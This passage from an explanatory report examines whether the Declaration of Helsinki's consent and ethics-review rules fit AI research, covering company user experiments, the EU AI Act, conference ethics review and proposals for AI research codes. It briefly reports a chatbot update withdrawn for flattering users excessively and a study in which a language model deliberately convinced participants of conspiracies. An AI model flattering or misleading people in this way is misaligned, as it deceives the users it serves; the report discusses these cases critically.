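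Because knowledge of this kind can be misused, the researchers also had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board considered the ethical risks of publishing, which go beyond the safety of the participants, and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies that includes developers of the tested models. Hong and colleagues report that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Under the Declaration, the researchers would have to disclose such an interest to participants. The interest does not in itself compromise the trial's approval, which came from a separate body.

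Studies that deliberately misinform participants can also have consent and approval. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate. Everyone the AI had tried to mislead received corrections before leaving. The researchers state that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki, although MIT's committee had ruled the studies exempt. An exemption generally spares researchers the full review that American rules would otherwise require, so it is doubtful whether it counts as the approval required by paragraph 23.

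### Why company tests rarely reach a committee

Companies experimented on users long before they offered chatbots. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what almost 700,000 people saw in their news feeds, showing some fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. The tone of the users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction as their feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 and argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy.

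No ethics committee reviewed the experiment before it ran. Cornell University, where the academic co-authors had worked on the study, decided that its board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. Under paragraph 26, accepting a data policy is not informed consent, because the users did not learn the aim, method or risks and could not refuse the experiment without giving up their accounts.

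Facebook did not legally need approval, for two reasons. The Common Rule focuses on federally funded research, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". When a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the more successful one, it uses the same method as a randomised trial but can call the purpose product improvement. This gives companies a bad incentive to keep their results to themselves, because an experiment attracts far more criticism when they publish it as science.

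Chatbot companies run such tests too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company said it had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. An ethics committee might have asked whether users' approval was the right way to measure the update's safety.

WHO adds practical reasons from health research: companies are not used to submitting studies to committees, they worry about revealing trade secrets, and their researchers, unlike physicians, have no formal obligations to patients. Some companies use internal committees or pay outside ones, which WHO says may be a poor substitute. Many large technology companies have also disbanded or downgraded their AI ethics teams in recent years.

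Sending every test of a button's colour to an ethics committee would be unreasonable, and WHO expects that committees could quickly be overwhelmed if they took on commercial research. The likely effect on users would be a better criterion for review than a test's stated purpose. A test that could change someone's mood, beliefs or health deserves review even if the company only wants a better product.

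### Three reasons why committees fit AI research badly

WHO thinks the present system of committees suits AI research badly for three reasons, two of which are unreviewed company research and the timing of review. Committees examine a study before it begins, but in AI research problems such as bias often appear late, or only once people use the results outside the study. The Zurich committee gave its opinion about seven months before the first comment appeared. Paragraph 23 partly addresses this by giving committees the right to monitor research, but WHO finds that they often neglect continuing review because they lack resources.

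Ethics committees are local, but AI research can take place in many countries at once, so several committees may give conflicting instructions. An experiment on social media may have no trial site or partner institution in the countries where its participants live. Paragraph 23 of the Declaration requires approval in the host country, but researchers on a forum like r/changemyview may not know where their participants live. More money for committees would not solve this. WHO suggests joint reviews between countries, though these need common standards.

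WHO also doubts that committees have enough expertise. Many members are volunteers, and a committee with too many studies and too little technical knowledge may treat review as a formality.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

The European Union has instead put a consent requirement for some company tests into product law. Article 60 of its AI Act covers developers who want to test a "high-risk" system under real-world conditions before selling it, outside the supervised test environments the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing.

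The developer must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law excludes tacit approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect the test unannounced and suspend it.

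Under Article 61, people must be told the aims and duration of the test, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to have a decision reversed. They must also receive a copy of their dated consent. The main exception is for law enforcement, where the developer may proceed without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people concerned and that their data are deleted afterwards.

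The consent rules are close to paragraph 26 of the Declaration, but the approval rules are weaker than paragraph 23, because a regulator's failure to respond can count as permission and the regulator need not be an ethics committee. Article 60 still keeps any ethical review that other laws require.

Amendments in July 2026 delayed the main duties for high-risk systems but not the testing rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these duties, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the testing rules in Article 60 became applicable. Article 60's consent condition refers directly to Article 61.

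The amendments also extended the European Union's rules on real-world testing. Article 60 originally covered only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, but it now also covers AI in many regulated products. The new Article 60a lets member states permit such tests for a further group of products if they first adopt a framework for the tests.

Under these dates, a company that tests a hiring system on job applicants today needs their consent, while one that skips the test and puts the system on the market has no high-risk duties until December 2027. The Act's definition of high risk leaves an even larger gap. It covers systems meant to influence elections but usually not general chatbots, so Articles 60 and 61 would not stop a company from testing a more flattering chatbot on its users.

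### Is the release of advanced AI an experiment on humanity?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extends the demand for consent from single tests to the development of advanced AI as a whole. In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people cannot fully explain, predict or control such systems. In interviews he has drawn a conclusion from this about research ethics. Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

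1. Developers cannot predict what an advanced AI system will do, so releasing it is an experiment on everyone it affects.
2. An experiment on people is ethical only if they give informed consent.
3. People can give informed consent only if they understand what they are consenting to.
4. Nobody, including the developers, understands what advanced AI will do.
5. Therefore nobody can consent to the experiment, and nobody can conduct it ethically.

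The first premise uses "experiment" loosely. Research ethics applies to studies meant to produce knowledge, whereas a release may simply be the sale of a product with uncertain effects. If uncertainty alone made something an experiment, the first railways and social networks would have been experiments too. But the product tests described above show that calling something an experiment can make little difference, so it would be unwise to reject the argument for this reason alone.

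The third premise is too strong. In the first trials of a new drug, neither participants nor researchers can know all its effects. Participants can still consent, because they can understand that the risks are partly unknown and decide whether to accept them. Paragraph 26 requires researchers to explain "potential risks", which is less than a full prediction. Participants also do not need to know how an intervention works. WHO notes that researchers test many medicines whose mechanism nobody can fully explain, and that this does not make the trials unethical.

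This reply defeats the claim that consent is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone has consented. Early drug trials involve a small number of volunteers, usually start with low doses and can stop if something goes wrong. A person who declines to take part runs no risk from the drug, whereas someone who never uses AI may still lose a job to it or suffer from an attack it made possible. Yampolskiy's argument would therefore be stronger if it claimed only that developers are imposing a risk on people whom nobody asked.

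The usual objection to the second premise is that societies do not ask each person to consent to public risks. Airports, chemical plants and power stations all endanger people who never agreed to them. If everyone at risk had to consent, a single refusal could stop any project, so legislatures and regulators decide for them. This is a good objection when the risk falls on a whole population, so the Declaration's rule of individual consent is the wrong standard for the release of a technology.

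However, the objection assumes that a public authority has weighed the risk and permitted it. The operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence before switching on the reactor. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get a permit before release. Until some authority has the power to refuse a release, a developer cannot claim that the public has agreed to the risk through its laws.

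## The Declaration as a template for codes of AI research

Rules on consent and review protect people only if researchers have a reason to follow them. The Declaration gives researchers two such reasons, and a code for AI research could do the same. It makes protecting participants a personal duty that an employer cannot cancel, and it says journals should refuse to publish research that breaks its principles. AI conferences have partly copied the publication rule, but AI researchers still have no comparable personal duty.

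### A duty the employer cannot cancel

Paragraph 3 repeats a pledge from the Declaration of Geneva, also by the World Medical Association: "The health and well-being of my patient will be my first consideration." Paragraph 4 applies the doctor's duty to patients who take part in research. Under paragraph 9, responsibility for protecting participants always rests with researchers and never with the participants, even after they have consented.

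Although these paragraphs don't mention employers, they bind the doctor personally, so a hospital or drug company cannot remove that duty by giving an order. A doctor who refuses to enrol a patient in a harmful study can appeal to a rule that the whole profession shares.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 cover only physicians, and paragraph 9 mentions other researchers only in its sentence on responsibility. A software engineer who works on a hospital trial therefore shares responsibility for the participants but has made no pledge to put anyone first. The drafters of a code for AI would have to decide whose interests should come first. The candidates include the customer who buys the system, the person who uses it and the person it makes decisions about.

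### What journals and conferences require

Some publishers apply the Declaration beyond medicine. Palgrave, an imprint of Springer Nature, applies its policy *Research involving human participants, their data or biological material* to any study with human participants. Authors must name the committee that approved or exempted the study and certify that they followed the Declaration "or comparable ethical standards". If their compliance is in doubt, they must show that a committee explicitly approved the doubtful parts. Researchers who start without approval usually cannot get it later, and the editor may then decline to send the paper to reviewers. Springer's *Submission guidelines* for one of its journals also call for a statement of compliance with the Declaration.

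The rule on late approval gives researchers a strong reason to go to a committee first. But the words "comparable ethical standards" weaken the policy, because the US Common Rule is presumably comparable and allows some covert experiments that the Declaration does not.

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject full papers much as journals do. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Under the code of ethics that NeurIPS adopted in 2023, authors who work with human participants should use their institution's review process. If no formal process exists, they may use "an equivalent informal process", such as a review by their peers. The handbook for the latest conference (NeurIPS, 2026) keeps this exception.

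A review by colleagues falls well short of paragraph 23, which requires a committee that can resist the researchers' influence. Such a review may be the best a student at a small college can do, but a company has less excuse because it can go to an outside board such as Advarra, which approved the biology trial near Boston.

In other respects the NeurIPS code is stricter than the Declaration. Authors must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, and the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

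The code's own page shows where to report violations but lists no penalties. Under the 2026 handbook, the penalties are that NeurIPS may reject a paper, revoke its publication after the conference, inform the authors' institutions and pass the authors' names to other conferences. In a call for ethics reviewers, however, NeurIPS (2026) explained that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process", that it takes place mainly when someone on the programme committee flags a concern, and that it leads to rejection only in rare cases of gross violation. The ethics reviewers advise the programme committee, which makes the decision. Ethics committees had a similar advisory role under the 1975 Declaration, but they reviewed the plan of a study, whereas conference reviewers see the finished work.

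### How far AI researchers comply

For *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to read 9,556 papers from NeurIPS and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these, 838 (8.8%) involved collecting new data from people. Most of the 838 did not mention ethical review, consent or payment.

| Share of these papers that report | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both |
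|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment of participants | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

The percentages imply that about 530 of the papers came from AAAI and that only about 14 of those reported consent.

Practice may be better than these figures indicate, because researchers can obtain consent without mentioning it in the paper. McKee also counted studies in which people only labelled data. Many AI researchers do not regard such workers as participants, so they may have thought that no rule applied. But neither point easily explains the large difference between the two conferences. A likely reason is that since 2021 NeurIPS has required authors to complete a checklist with questions on ethical review and pay. If so, it takes a conference fairly little effort to change what researchers report.

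Changing what they do seems to be harder. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and reviews. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues looked for flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found 446 that later appeared elsewhere. They then compared the two versions of each paper:

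- In 217 cases (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern.
- In 153 cases (34%), they had mainly changed how they discussed it, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations.
- In 76 cases (17%), they had changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing names from a data set or obtaining consent.

In 25 cases the researchers also read the full correspondence between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so authors could reasonably hope that reviewers at the next conference would not notice it.

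The study probably understates the effect of flags, because it leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of one and those who improved a paper that ICLR then accepted. It also does not establish how many of the flags were justified. Even so, 17% is low for a process meant to change research. A plausible reason is that authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time reviewers read the paper. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences require an early ethics submission. An early submission would bring conferences closer to the Declaration's rule of prior approval.

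Neither proposal would affect a company that does not want to publish. In medicine, the Declaration addresses this problem by making it a duty to publish results. AI researchers could not safely copy that duty without exceptions, because some results, such as a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, may do more harm once public.

### Harm to people outside the study

The largest mismatch between the Declaration and AI research is that much AI research has no participants. A team that trains a face recognition system on licensed photographs may harm nobody in the process, yet a government could later use the system to track down dissidents. The Declaration covers almost none of this downstream harm. Paragraph 17 requires researchers to weigh the risks to people "involved in the research" against the benefits to them and to others with the same condition, but it does not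 require them to weigh risks to outsiders. The main exception is paragraph 11, which covers harm to the environment.

In medicine this omission does little damage. A drug that would harm future patients will usually harm some trial participants first, and a regulator examines the trial results before anyone can sell the drug. An AI system can be harmless to everyone who helped test it but dangerous when other people use it, and in most fields no regulator has to approve it first.

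US rules go further than the Declaration by telling ethics committees not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they assess. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) quote this federal regulation in *ESR*. A good argument for the restriction is that, without it, a committee could block a study of immigration or policing because its members disliked the policies the findings might support. But the restriction also means that a university with a conscientious ethics committee may have nobody who asks what a new AI system might do to the public. Many committees do not review such projects at all, because the object of study is an algorithm and not a person.

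#### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues set up a separate board at Stanford University to ask that question. They gave it influence through funding: an AI institute at the university agreed not to release grants until the applicants had completed the review. The process has four steps:

1. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal, usually about a page for small grants. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
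2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merit.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals and comment on the risks. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The board either recommends funding or asks the applicants to respond, as many times as necessary. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

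In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. It asked for a response from the applicants for all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones. The applicants for a large project on AI tutors, for example, had to explain how they would avoid replacing teachers, and they committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. For 26 of the small projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

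Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. In interviews, though, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made. One of them had rebuilt the project around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already complete.

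These results come from the people who designed the board. A third of the researchers did not answer the survey, and some had applied for the grant because of the ethics review. Nobody has measured whether the projects did less harm. However, the board reached researchers while most of them could still change their plans, and it required little paperwork. The board approved every proposal, which is consistent with its aim of improving projects rather than stopping them, but it is unclear what would happen if a researcher refused to cooperate. The method also depends on researchers needing the money, so a company that funds its own work would have no reason to submit to such a board.

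#### China's review rules

China has put downstream harm into its general rules on research. Its trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, which the science ministry and other bodies issued in 2023, took effect that December. They cover research with human participants and other research that could create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Universities, companies and other institutions that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. Outside experts must review the committee's decision on the riskiest projects, which include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety is at stake. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI and invited comments.

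The Chinese rules cover companies, which were outside the reach of Stanford's board. But "public order" is a broad term, and a committee could use it to stop research merely because the government dislikes it. The American restriction guards against this danger. A code that asks committees to consider downstream harm therefore needs to define the harms narrowly, for instance as injury, discrimination or unlawful surveillance.

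### When the developer decides

Outside China, the company that built the system usually makes the decision about downstream harm. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself to release the GPT-4o update that flattered users and then to withdraw it.

A developer has one advantage over an ethics committee, because its staff probably understand the model better than any outside volunteers could.

The committee has the advantage of being able to stop people who want to go ahead. Under paragraph 23, it must also work transparently and include at least one member of the public. OpenAI chose how to test its update, judged the results and decided to release it, and no ethics committee had the power to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell how often a company has released a model that an independent committee would have rejected.

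### Is medicine the right model?

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading. In his view, principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A company that builds software for insurers or criminal courts works for those clients and owes its fiduciary duty to its shareholders, while the people whose premiums or sentences depend on the software may want something different.

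The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it repeatedly, often after scandals. The code now gives detailed guidance on particular practices. Software engineers have codes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineers' institute IEEE, but Mittelstadt finds these short and theoretical by comparison.

**Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees and earlier cases to help them decide what a principle requires. A developer who has promised that a system will be "fair" has to choose between several definitions of fairness, and Bernstein and colleagues note that a system generally cannot satisfy all of them at once.

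A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a member expelled from the ACM can carry on writing software, because the job needs no licence in most countries. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

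Mittelstadt's argument is strongest for companies. University researchers already have committees and an academic culture more receptive to ethical questions, and McKee's figures suggest that a conference can influence them. Some of the argument is also out of date, because the European Union has adopted the AI Act since Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework. But the Act puts its duties on companies, and it doesn't give individual engineers a licence or a professional duty that would override an employer's instructions. Mittelstadt points out that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences.

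He still recommends ethical rules for AI, directed at organisations as well as individuals. He also recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with face recognition for the police.

Others are more optimistic about the medical model. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, recommended in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019) that the technology sector adopt ethical codes, set up ethics committees and respect people's autonomy. Her proposal answers part of Mittelstadt's objection, because committees are one of the methods he says AI lacks. Elizabeth Seger concedes in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules. She thinks they are mainly valuable for influencing the culture in which developers work. That is compatible with the meta-analysis, which found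 that codes work when they become part of an organisation's culture, but it does not explain how a company under commercial pressure would develop such a culture.

For its first eleven years, the Declaration had no committees like those that now do most to apply it. The lack of good methods in AI today is therefore a weak reason to give up on codes.

The history is less helpful on the other conditions. In 1964 the WMA could build on the patients, licences and long professional tradition that doctors already had. AI researchers can write codes and set up committees, as doctors did, but they cannot license themselves or release one another from an employer's orders, so a duty as strong as the doctor's would need legislation.
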